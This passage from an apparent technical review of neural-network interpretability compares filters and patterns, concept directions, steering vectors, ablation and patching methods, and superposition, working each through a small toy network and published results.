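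They also simulated 64 channels in which the signal made up 10% of the activity, a distractor 60% and other noise 30%. Across 100 datasets, the patterns correlated at 0.96 to 0.99 with the signal's true distribution, while the classifier weights correlated at only 0.44 to 0.76. Penalties on the weights helped, but the penalised classifiers still gave large weights to channels that contained the distractor and no signal.

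The plain covariance of each channel with the label did as well as the patterns. So when the label is known, one can compute its pattern one neuron at a time, without a classifier. For two labels, that covariance is proportional to the difference between the class means, so ranking neurons by the size of their pattern entries gives the Probeless ranking from the previous section.

### The toy network's filter and pattern

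The toy network's output is o = 2(h2 − h3) = y, so its variance is 1 and each pattern entry is a unit's covariance with y.

| Unit | Filter | Pattern | Filter × pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 = 5n | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 = 0.5y + n | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| h3 = n | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| h4 = 0.8y | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The filter gives h3 as much weight as h2, although h3 holds no information about the label. The pattern's entry for h3 is zero, but its largest entry is for h4, which the network never uses. The filter shows how the output would respond to a small change in a unit, while the pattern shows where in the layer the output's value is visible.

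Rewiring the network to read y from h4 alone, as in the second section, changes neither the activations nor the output, so the pattern stays the same. The filter then has only one nonzero weight, but the pattern is still spread over two units. A sparse probe therefore doesn't show that the signal is sparse.

Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry gives the share of the output's variance that each unit supplies after cancellation. The shares always add up to 1. In the toy network, h2 supplies all of the variance, whereas contribution variance also gave h3 a high score.

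Whether h3 should get a score of zero depends partly on what the score is for. Statisticians call a variable like h3 a suppressor, because it improves a prediction only by removing noise from another variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) proves for a two-variable model that the pattern gives the suppressor no importance, while two scores based on disturbing the inputs can give it some. Much of this literature treats any importance for a suppressor as a false positive. That makes sense when the goal is to locate information, but deleting h3 on that basis would leave the network no better than guessing.

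### Carrying the split into deep networks

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, applied the idea to every neuron of an image classifier. Each neuron receives a vector x from the layer below and computes y = w·x before its nonlinearity. They split the input into x = s + d, where the signal s accounts for the neuron's value and the distractor d does not:

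w·s = y and w·d = 0

"Signal" here means the part of the input that varies with the neuron's own value, not with a task label. These two conditions don't determine s, because infinitely many vectors satisfy them. Kindermans and colleagues therefore added a test. If an estimate S(x) captures the whole signal, nothing in the remainder x − S(x) should predict y. They scored an estimate by

ρ(S) = 1 − max over v of corr(w·x, v·(x − S(x)))

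where v is any set of weights on the remainder. A score of 1 means that no linear readout of the remainder correlates with y.

Several older methods for visualising what a neuron detects assume that the signal points along the filter, which gives the estimate S(x) = w(w·x)/(w·w). For the toy network's output, that estimate is (0, 0.25y, −0.25y, 0). The remainder, (5n, 0.25y + n, 0.25y + n, 0.8y), still determines y exactly, so ρ is 0. The pattern gives the estimate (0, 0.5y, 0, 0.8y) and the remainder (5n, n, n, 0), so ρ is 1.

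In a deep network, many neurons pass through a rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero. Such a neuron only has to cancel distractors accurately when y is positive, because the rectifier erases whatever is left when y is negative. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimated one pattern for each case. The pattern for positive values is

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (w·E₊[xy] − w·E₊[x]E[y])

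where E₊ averages over the inputs with y > 0 and E over all inputs. The numerator is a covariance restricted to the positive cases, and the denominator sets the scale so that w·a₊ = 1.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution both reuse the backward pass that computes gradients. PatternNet replaces each weight vector w with a₊ to project the estimated signal back to the input image. PatternAttribution replaces w with the entry-by-entry product of w and a₊ to estimate how much each part of the image contributes to the output. The last column of the toy table shows this product for a single linear layer.

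Kindermans and colleagues tested the estimates on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional and three dense layers. In the first layer, the filter captured some of the signal, but in higher layers it did little better than a random direction. The learned patterns did much better in every layer, and using two patterns per neuron helped most in the dense layers. These results are good evidence that cancelling distractors is a large part of what the weights do in a real network. They are weaker evidence for the patterns, because Kindermans and colleagues derived the patterns from ρ, the same criterion they used to score them, although they measured it on new images.

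A second test of the whole network ranked patches of an image by attribution, blanked them out in that order and measured how fast the classifier lost confidence in its original answer. PatternAttribution with two patterns made confidence drop fastest, by a large margin. With a single linear pattern, it did worse than a ranking based on filters and beat only a random order. A good estimate of the signal for individual neurons therefore doesn't guarantee a good explanation of the whole network.

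Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, raised a more serious objection. They found that seven of the eight methods they examined that modify the backward pass, including PatternAttribution, produce explanations that don't depend on the parameters of later layers. Such explanations can't account for a decision that depends on those layers. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the heatmaps from these methods show which input information the network uses, not how much each part of the input matters. If so, they are still useful, but not for ranking neurons by their effect on an answer.

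### Directions for concepts

A concept activation vector is a direction in the hidden state that represents a concept, such as stripes or a band-aid in a photograph. Researchers usually take it from the weights of a linear classifier that separates images with the concept from images without it. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out that this direction is a filter, and give two reasons why it can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activity.

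Scale and noise can both turn a classifier's direction away from the signal. If a neuron carries the signal with activations a thousand times larger, the classifier needs only a thousandth of the weight on it, so its direction turns towards other neurons as the signal becomes stronger. If the noise is stronger in one direction, the classifier turns away from that direction to reduce the spread of its scores, even if this also takes it away from the concept. Pahde and colleagues replace the classifier's direction with the pattern, which for a yes-or-no concept is the difference between the two class means.

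To test this, they inserted artefacts into medical images, such as a timestamp on skin photographs, and measured the true change by comparing each image's hidden state with and without the artefact. They also used artificial images of birds whose body parts could be swapped one at a time. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three datasets, the pattern was closer to the true change than the classifier's weights were, although the classifier separated the two groups of images better. Rescaling the activations beforehand narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The comparison favours the pattern, because both it and the true change are differences in activation, but the true change is the right target for anyone who wants to add or remove a concept.

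The error matters when researchers test whether a network uses a concept. A common test, TCAV, multiplies the output's gradient by the concept direction and counts how often the result is positive. In the toy network, the output doesn't depend on n, so the product should be 0. The gradient is (0, 2, −2, 0), and multiplying it by the pattern of n, (5, 1, 1, 0), does give 0. But multiplying it by the smallest classifier weights that recover n, about (0.19, 0.03, 0.04, −0.02), gives −0.02 on every input. Because TCAV counts only signs, this tiny error looks like a consistent negative influence.

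Pahde and colleagues also used the directions to make networks unlearn artefacts. They fine-tuned each network with a penalty on the output's sensitivity along the concept direction, then measured what share of the network's attribution still fell on the artefact. The table gives that share for VGG-16.

| Direction used for the penalty | Inserted timestamp | Real band-aids |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 62% | 51% |
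| Classifier weights (four kinds) | 54–60% | 43–50% |
| Pattern | 26% | 31% |

The results were less clear for other networks. In ResNet-18, the pattern raised accuracy on images with an inserted timestamp from 54% to 73%, compared with at most 60% for classifier weights, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%. In the same network, all four sets of classifier weights did at least as well as the pattern on hand X-rays with altered brightness. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier weights (filters) when the aim is only to detect whether a concept is present.

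### When the pattern misleads

A pattern includes everything that correlates with the variable. Suppose y and n in the toy network have a correlation of 0.2 instead of 0. The filter doesn't change and the output is still exactly y, but the pattern becomes (1, 0.7, 0.2, 0.8). Unit h1 now ranks first, although the network doesn't use it and it carries information about the label only through n.

Balancing the two variables in the data would avoid this, but that isn't always possible. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) instead adds a penalty that pushes the directions of different concepts towards right angles, so that changing one concept doesn't change those correlated with it. This assumes that the network represents the concepts at right angles, which isn't quite true even in the toy network, where the patterns of y and n have a cosine of 0.10.

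An output's pattern also depends on how well the network cancels its distractors. If the weight on h3 were −1.5 instead of −2, the output would be y + 0.5n. It would still have the right sign on every input, but its pattern would be (2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.64), again with h1 first. Haufe and colleagues advise checking how accurately a readout recovers its variable before interpreting the pattern. In this example, computing the pattern from the label instead of the output removes the dependence on cancellation.

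Nonlinear codes are harder to handle. If one unit holds n and another holds y·n, multiplying them recovers the label exactly, but neither unit covaries with the label, so both have a pattern entry of zero. According to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), solutions for linear models are unlikely to carry over to nonlinear settings in general, and nobody had validated PatternNet or PatternAttribution on data with a known answer. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) fit a linear model to the network's behaviour around one input and convert its weights into a pattern. This reduced the importance wrongly given to suppressors on the XAI-TRIS benchmark, but the method explains only one input at a time.

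### Detecting and steering in language models

The same choice arises in language models, where researchers use directions both to detect concepts and to steer behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between a filter and a pattern:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the class means, Σ is the covariance within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, Σ has little effect and the direction is the mean difference. As λ shrinks, the direction turns away from the distractors. When λ is zero and Σ has an inverse, the pattern of the resulting filter is the mean difference.

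In three models and for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, detection was best when λ was close to the average variance within the classes, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was best when λ was 10 to 316 times larger, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. All directions were compared at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In a wider test over ten layers, the same ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

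A possible reason that a pattern steers better than a filter is that a push along the mean difference moves the hidden state roughly as a real change of label would, so the later layers are more likely to respond as they do to real inputs. In a linear network, the most efficient push is along the network's own filter, but a probe's filter is fitted to cancel distractors for the probe, and the network may use the hidden state differently. Sadeghi and Becker found support for this explanation by predicting behaviour on the assumption that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects it. The predicted curve correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured one.

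The mean difference isn't always the best choice, however. For sentiment, directions between the mean difference and the filter steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference alone. Most of that gain disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the same texts that they steered, and a clear advantage remained in only one of the three models.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean difference is the single shift that best moves the hidden states of negative examples onto those of their positive counterparts, measured by squared distance. The proof doesn't cover the model's behaviour, but in their experiments on a Llama chat model, the mean difference also gave the highest accuracy on all seven behaviours they tried to induce, such as refusing a request. On refusal, it reached 90%, compared with 80%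 for a classifier's weights. Part of that gap could come from strength rather than direction, because the classifier's vector may have been too short even at the largest strength they tried.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that mean differences were among the best methods for detecting concepts, which seems to conflict with the advantage of filters. One possible reason is that it used only 144 training examples per concept, which may be too few for a classifier to learn which distractors to cancel.

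Logistic-regression weights and mean differences can also point in almost the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosines between them of 0.94 to 0.99 in three of four cases, and 0.80 in the fourth, where the classes overlapped more. The similarity may depend partly on training, because Im and Li show that a classifier's first training step points close to the mean difference and that later steps can move away from it.

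*General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) provides a clear counterexample outside language models. It steered an image generator towards a breed of dog, the kuvasz. A learned direction that takes covariance into account reached 30.5% accuracy, compared with 6.2% for a difference of means, which produced mostly similar dogs standing in profile. The comparison covers only one class, but it shows that a mean difference can pick up the typical pose of the examples along with the concept.

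## How is a neuron's effect on the output measured?

Setting a neuron to a different value shows whether the output depends on it. The size of the effect varies with the replacement value and with the output measure m, a single number that summarises the network's answer. For language models, m is usually the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct next word minus its raw score for a wrong one.

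### Ablation

Let m(x) be the output measure on input x, and m(x; hᵢ ← v) its value when we force neuron i to v. The effect of ablating the neuron is the average over inputs of

m(x) − m(x; hᵢ ← v)

The value v is usually zero (zero ablation), the neuron's average activation (mean ablation) or its activation on another input drawn at random (resample ablation).

Setting a neuron to zero may give it a value far from any it normally takes. The later layers then receive a hidden state unlike any from training, which alone can damage the output, as happened when the massive activations in Llama 2 were set to zero. Mean ablation keeps a neuron's usual level and removes only its variation, but the mean can be an unusual value too. For example, a neuron that is 0 on half of the inputs and 10 on the rest has a mean of 5, a value it never takes. Resampling always gives the neuron a realistic value,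 but that value may never occur together with the other neurons' values.

In the toy network, every unit has a mean of zero, so zero and mean ablation have the same effect. Without h2 the output is −2n, and without h3 it is y + 2n. Both have the right sign on only half of the inputs, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Ablating h1 or h4 changes nothing. With resampling, accuracy falls to 50% for h2 but only to 75% for h3, because the new value of n equals the old one half of the time. When it doesn't, the two copies of n no longer cancel, and the output has a magnitude of 3 or 5 instead of the usual 1.

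### Patching between paired inputs

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a matched input x′ that differs from x only in the task variable. To study subject-verb agreement, for example, Arora, Wu and colleagues pair "The parents" with "The parent", which changes the right verb from "are" to "is". The effect of patching neuron i is

m(x; hᵢ ← hᵢ(x′)) − m(x)

In the toy network, we can run an input with y = −1 and patch in a unit's activation from the input with y = +1 and the same n. Units h1 and h3 have the same value on both inputs, so patching them has no effect. Patching h4 changes its value by 1.6, but the output stays the same because h4 isn't connected to it. Patching h2 raises its value by 1, which moves the output by 2, from −1 to +1.

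| Score | h1 = 5n | h2 = 0.5y + n | h3 = n | h4 = 0.8y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after zero or mean ablation | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy after resample ablation | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Effect of patching, n fixed | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute activation × gradient | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Ablation finds both units the output depends on: h2, which carries the signal, and h3, which only cancels h2's distractor. Patching finds only h2. The score in the last row uses no paired input and is as high for h3 as for h2.

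Patching isolates the signal only if the two inputs are well matched. If n also changes from −1 to +1, the effects become 6 for h2 and −4 for h3. The choice of pair also determines which task the scores apply to. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of replacing a name in a sentence with a random one. The task is then to prefer the correct name over a random one, which differs from producing the correct name.

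### Estimating all the effects at once

Exact patching takes one run per neuron for every pair of inputs, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each position in the text. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

sᵢ = (hᵢ(x′) − hᵢ(x)) · ∂m/∂hᵢ

The formula takes the gradient at x and treats the rest of the network as a straight line with that slope. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all the neurons. In the toy network, the output is linear in the hidden units, so the formula gives exactly 0, 2, 0 and 0. When there is no paired input, researchers often replace hᵢ(x′) with zero. Apart from its sign, the result is activation × gradient, the score that did best among the eight compared on Llama 3.1 8B.

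The estimate fails when the slope at x is a poor guide to the effect of a larger change. Suppose the toy network's final output is tanh(5o), which is nearly flat at o = −1 and o = +1 and steep in between. Patching h2 still moves the output by 2.00, but attribution patching estimates 0.002 because the curve is nearly flat at the starting point. *AtP* (2024) describes this problem in attention layers, where a saturated softmax (the function that turns attention scores into weights) hides the effects of some components. It addresses this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for what follows.

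Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over K points between x and x′:

sᵢ = (hᵢ(x′) − hᵢ(x)) · (1/K) Σₖ gᵢ(k/K)

Here gᵢ(α) is the gradient at a fraction α of the way from x to x′, and k runs from 1 to K. In the tanh example, five points give an estimate of 1.72 and ten give 2.00. If all the neurons in a layer move along the path together and K is large, their scores add up to the total change in the output, a property called completeness. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, also includes a variant for paths that cross flat regions, which takes about twice as much computation for the same number of points.

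There are several ways to apply the idea to hidden neurons. IG-inputs moves the network's input from x to x′ in small steps, which changes every hidden neuron along the way. IG-activations moves the hidden activations themselves, layer by layer, so the computation required also grows with the number of layers. IG-inputs multiplies the average gradient by the neuron's total change. Arora, Wu and colleagues point out that a neuron therefore scores zero if its activation rises along the path and then falls back to its starting value, even if the output responded differently to the rise and the fall. An older method, conductance, avoids this by multiplying the gradient at each step by the neuron's change in that step.

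*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order correction to attribution patching, which uses the curvature of the output as well as its slope. For one attention head, the paper found that plain attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. In one comparison, the top five heads by attribution patching overlapped by 70.1% with the top five by exact patching. The overlap was 73.0% for integrated gradients with ten steps and 83.2% for a five-step version of the correction.

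### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, aims for a better estimate from a single backward pass. The forward pass stays the same, but the backward pass treats part of each nonlinear operation as a constant. The version that Arora, Wu and colleagues use for Llama has four rules:

| Operation | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation, which divides a vector by its typical size | Hold the typical size constant |
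| SiLU, the nonlinearity x·σ(x) | Hold σ(x) constant |
| Attention, a weighted sum over positions | Hold the weights constant |
| Gated MLP, a product of two terms | Halve the gradient |

The score has the same form as attribution patching, but with the gradient of this altered network:

RelPᵢ = (hᵢ(x′) − hᵢ(x)) · ∂m_frozen/∂hᵢ

The half rule prevents double counting. If a gate of 2 multiplies a linear term of 3, the product is 6, but value times gradient gives 6 for each factor and 12 in total. Halving each gradient makes the scores add up to 6.

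In the tanh example, the same approach treats tanh(5o) as c·o and holds c constant at its value for o = −1, which is about 1. One pass then gives the correct estimate for h2, 2.00. This is partly luck, because c is the same at o = +1. If a patch moved o from −1 to 3, RelP would estimate a change of 4, but the output would still change by only 2. Because RelP also holds the attention weights constant, its estimate leaves out any effect a neuron has by changing which positions the model attends to.

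RelP does well despite these approximations. On eight language models, it approximated exact patching more accurately than attribution patching did, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs (*RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025). Arora, Wu and colleagues used it to choose neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. It beat integrated gradients with ten backward passes in almost all settings. Keeping only about 200 MLP activations nearly preserved the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them nearly removed it.

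### Effects that cancel

A neuron's effects on different inputs can average out to zero, even when each is measured exactly. Suppose we score the toy network by its margin y·o, which is positive when the answer is right and serves as a logit difference. Ablating h3 changes the margin from 1 to 1 + 2yn, which is 3 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. Accuracy falls to 50%, but the average margin is still 1, so someone who looked only at the average would conclude that h3 doesn't matter.

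Averaging the absolute effects would reveal h3 but hide whether a neuron helps or harms the right answer. The choice between signed and absolute effects also matters in image classifiers. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) applied integrated gradients to ResNet-50. In the network's early layers, channels with large positive contributions in some parts of an image tended to have large negative ones in others, so adding them up can make a channel with large contributions look unimportant. In later layers, the positive and negative contributions were less closely related.

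### Neurons that act together

Scoring neurons one at a time can also miss those that compensate for each other. Suppose that the output is the larger of two neurons, and that both are 1 on x and 0 on x′. There are two ways to patch neuron i:

noising effect = m(x) − m(x; hᵢ ← hᵢ(x′))

denoising effect = m(x′; hᵢ ← hᵢ(x)) − m(x′)

Noising replaces a neuron's value in the clean run with its value from the corrupted run, and denoising does the reverse. The two can give different results. For example, two neurons might both be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If the output is the larger of the two, noising either neuron has no effect, because the other is still 1, but denoising either one restores the output completely. If the output is the smaller of the two, noising either neuron drops it to 0, and denoising either one leaves it at 0. Noising therefore tests whether a neuron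 is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient.

Language models contain backup components that take over when others are ablated. GPT-2 can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. A group of attention heads called name movers normally contributes much of the signal for "Mary", but other heads compensate when researchers ablate them. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) report a noising effect of 0.14 for the primary heads and 0.74 for the backups. When they held varying sets of later components at their original values to prevent compensation, the effect rose to 1.16 for the primary heads and fell to 0.60 for the backups.

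In the toy network, if we set the whole layer to zero and restore only one unit, accuracy never exceeds 50%. Restoring h2 and h3 together brings it to 100%, so a search for single sufficient units would find none.

Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, score whole sets of units instead. A mask specifies which units to keep and which to set to zero. The method gives each mask a probability proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the network's accuracy on the task under that mask. Most of the probable masks therefore keep a unit that is necessary for the task, they usually remove one that interferes, and about half keep an irrelevant one. The importance of a unit is 1 − H, where H is the entropy in bits of whether the mask keeps it. If we cap accuracy at 95% in the toy network to avoid dividing by zero, and count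 an output of zero as a guess, h2 and h3 each have an importance of 0.56 and the other two units have none.

Nam and colleagues applied this to a small network that predicts the properties of 350 animals. Its 36 tasks are classes of property, such as an animal's size or behaviour, and a layer of 24 units represents the task. Many units with high activations had low importance. Knowing the whole mask reduced uncertainty about the task by 82.6% on average, while knowing whether the mask kept one given unit reduced that uncertainty by about 4.21%.

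The small amounts of information from separate units are enough to account for the 82.6%, since 4.21% multiplied by 24 units is about 101%. The figures therefore don't show that the units matter only in combination. Within a task, dependence between units accounted for only 4.62% of the entropy. The method can detect sets like h2 and h3, but this network seems to rely little on them. The method is also hard to scale, since 24 units already have nearly 17 million possible masks.

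### How the methods compare on a shared benchmark

The circuit track of MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests how well these scores identify the parts of a language model that a task depends on. Most entries score attention heads and whole MLP blocks (nodes), or the connections between them (edges), rather than single neurons. The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues supply a fixed counterfactual for every input, so all methods are tested on the same contrast.

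To evaluate a ranking, the benchmark keeps the top fraction k of the components and patches all the others with their counterfactual values. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's logit difference survives:

f(k) = (m(kept part) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing kept))

Two scores then summarise f over ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

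The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how much a circuit's components push the model towards the right answer, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the whole model's, so lower is better.

Arora, Wu and colleagues added RelP to the CMD results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Easy science | Hard science | Mean |
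|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| IG-inputs, edges | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| IG-activations, edges | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, nodes | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Attribution patching, nodes | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
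| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

On average, RelP only ties with plain attribution patching on edges, though the paper's main text calls it the best attribution method on the benchmark. RelP's advantage was much clearer for the individual neurons in the agreement task. Scoring nodes does badly partly because including a node also includes all of its outgoing edges, so a small circuit can contain only a few nodes.

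Exact patching doesn't always give the best results either. On indirect object identification, patching edges one by one gave a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5, where IG-inputs reached 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples because each run took so long, and that the effects of patching edges individually may not predict what happens when many edges change together. Counterfactual patching also led to better circuits than mean ablation, which is expected because the evaluation uses counterfactual patching too.

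In the original results, IG-inputs on edges did best on average. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two simple improvements. One team averaged the scores of several methods and got the highest CPR among the submissions. Another removed edges whose score changed sign between samples of the training data and got especially good CMD results.

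As of September 2026, the leading method learns a score for each component. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) draw a random circuit size k at each training step, patch the components outside the current top k, and adjust the scores to preserve the model's answer. They report an average of 5.6 on the official leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

That lead is weaker evidence than it seems that the circuits explain the model well. A circuit that matched the model perfectly at every size would have a CPR of 1, so at least 4.6 of the 5.6 points come from circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. Arora, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it, and they add a measure that gives small circuits more weight. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that their method,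 which learns to score sets of components, beats the published Matryoshka circuits on CMD and on how much of the task is lost when the circuit is removed. The ranking of methods therefore depends on whether the aim is to find components that help the right answer or to reproduce the model's behaviour.

### Do different kinds of reasoning use different neurons?

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution patching to look for specialised neurons in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Its 46 tasks cover four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of inputs with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16".

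Melander and colleagues scored every MLP neuron for each task. The score is a difference in activation times a gradient, so it is high only if the neuron both responds to the contrast and affects the answer. In the toy network, h4 has the largest difference but a gradient of zero, h3 has a gradient of −2 but no difference, and only h2 has both a difference and a nonzero gradient. The researchers call these two factors the receptive field (what a neuron responds to) and the projective field (what it influences), terms borrowed from neuroscience.

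Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and compared the lists. The overlap (the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one) averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains.

They then replaced the top neurons for one task with their values from the alternative inputs and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% for tasks in other domains.

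| Domain of the replaced neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The ablations are good evidence of some specialisation, although the effect is much weaker for social reasoning than for formal reasoning. The domains are not fully separate, because even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than two random lists of this length, which would overlap by only about 0.05%. Within a domain, an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks share only about 23% of their top neurons.

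The domains also differ in vocabulary, which could produce a similar pattern without any specialised reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of the words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from the other domains but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. However, GPT-2 is far smaller than the other models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning ability. Neuron overlap still carried information about the domains after directly controlling for prompt similarity, which gives further support for specialised reasoning.

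The lists probably leave out neurons like h3, which help produce the answer but have the same activation on both inputs. Han and colleagues got similar results with zero and mean ablation, but they ablated neurons that attribution patching had already selected, so those tests can't show whether tasks in different domains share neurons like h3.

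## Does the signal sit in single neurons or in directions across many?

Most of the scores described so far rate each neuron separately, which makes sense only if single neurons are the right units. In the toy network they aren't quite the right units, because the answer is the difference between h2 and h3, which is a direction across two neurons. If trained networks usually work like this, researchers should rank directions instead of neurons.

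### Superposition

Barez and colleagues trace the idea that a network can spread a concept over many units back at least to Geoffrey Hinton's work in 1986. The claim that networks use superposition, storing more features than they have neurons, is stronger because it requires the features' directions to overlap.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an introduction for lay readers, describes two neurons that hold five concepts. One way to do this is to place the concepts at equal angles around a circle:

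| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To read concept 2, we multiply the two activations by 0.31 and 0.95 and add the results. When only one concept is present, the total is 1 for concept 2, 0.31 for concept 1 or 3, and −0.81 for concept 4 or 5, so a cut-off of 0.4 gives the right answer. But if concepts 1 and 3 occur together, their activations add up to 0.19 and 0.59. The readout for concept 2 is then 0.62, although concept 2 is absent, and the readouts for concepts 1 and 3 are only 0.19. So superposition works well only if few interfering concepts are present at once.

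Interference is much weaker in a large layer. Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, and two random directions in it typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. The stream can hold far more than 4,096 directions if they can overlap by this much.

Neuron A in the table is positive for three different concepts. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) describes superposition as this mixing of unrelated patterns in single units. But the mixing is what researchers observe, and packing many features into few neurons is only one possible explanation for it.

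The residual stream has no privileged basis, which is another reason to prefer directions there. The choice between directions and single neurons is harder for MLP activations, which do have one.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, PCA can't find them all. Its components are at right angles to each other, so there can't be more of them than there are neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) drops this restriction. It turns a hidden state x into a much longer list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

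f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

Here g is usually a rectifier. The weights and offsets come from training, which in the standard version minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the features to zero. Each column of W_dec is the unit-length direction of one feature. Researchers can ablate or patch features, or compute attribution scores for them, as they would neurons.

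One possible dictionary for the toy network has two features for n and two for y, one for each sign. The features for y supply the whole output. Removing the features for n doesn't change the output, because n enters h2 and h3 in equal amounts and cancels. The dictionary therefore separates the signal from the distractor, which no score for h2 or h3 alone can do.

But a dictionary with one feature for each of the four possible inputs also rebuilds the hidden state exactly, and its penalty is smaller because its activations add up to 5.3 on average, compared with 6.1 for the first dictionary. The training loss is therefore lower with features such as "y = +1 and n = −1", none of which represents the label alone.

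Large SAEs have related problems. Arora and colleagues mention that features can split into narrower ones, and that imperfect reconstruction leaves an error term that nobody can interpret. Barez and colleagues also list features that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when training starts from a different random seed. More fundamentally, Shilov and colleagues point out that an SAE learns to reconstruct activations rather than to capture what the model computes with them. It can therefore use many features to represent activity that has no effect on the task, as PCA can.

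### Distributed alignment search

Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 to find the directions that hold a particular variable. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used it in *Arithmetic in the Wild* to study how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?"

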